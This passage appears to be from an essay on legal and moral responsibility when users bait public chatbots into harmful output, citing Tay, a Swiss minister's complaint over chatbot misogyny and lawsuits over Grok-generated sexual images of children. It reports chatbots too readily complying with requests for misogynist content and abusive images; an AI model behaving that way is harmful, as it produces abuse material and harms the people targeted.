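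A user's guilt doesn't reduce the company's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. Since Tay, every operator of a public chatbot has had reason to expect that people will bait it. If a model complies too readily, users can exploit that defect, and only the company can repair it. Users are still to blame for what they deliberately ask for, and more so if they publish it.

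The courts may reach a similar view. Keller-Sutter's complaint, which names no one, is partly meant to settle whether platforms and their operators can be criminally liable along with the person who wrote the prompt. Prosecutors in Bern have since opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. In the United States, claims against both a user and xAI could succeed. xAI has sued a user over sexual images of children made with Grok, while other people are suing xAI over the images Grok produced, Masnick and Bode report in *grok*, a page of posts on the blog Techdirt.
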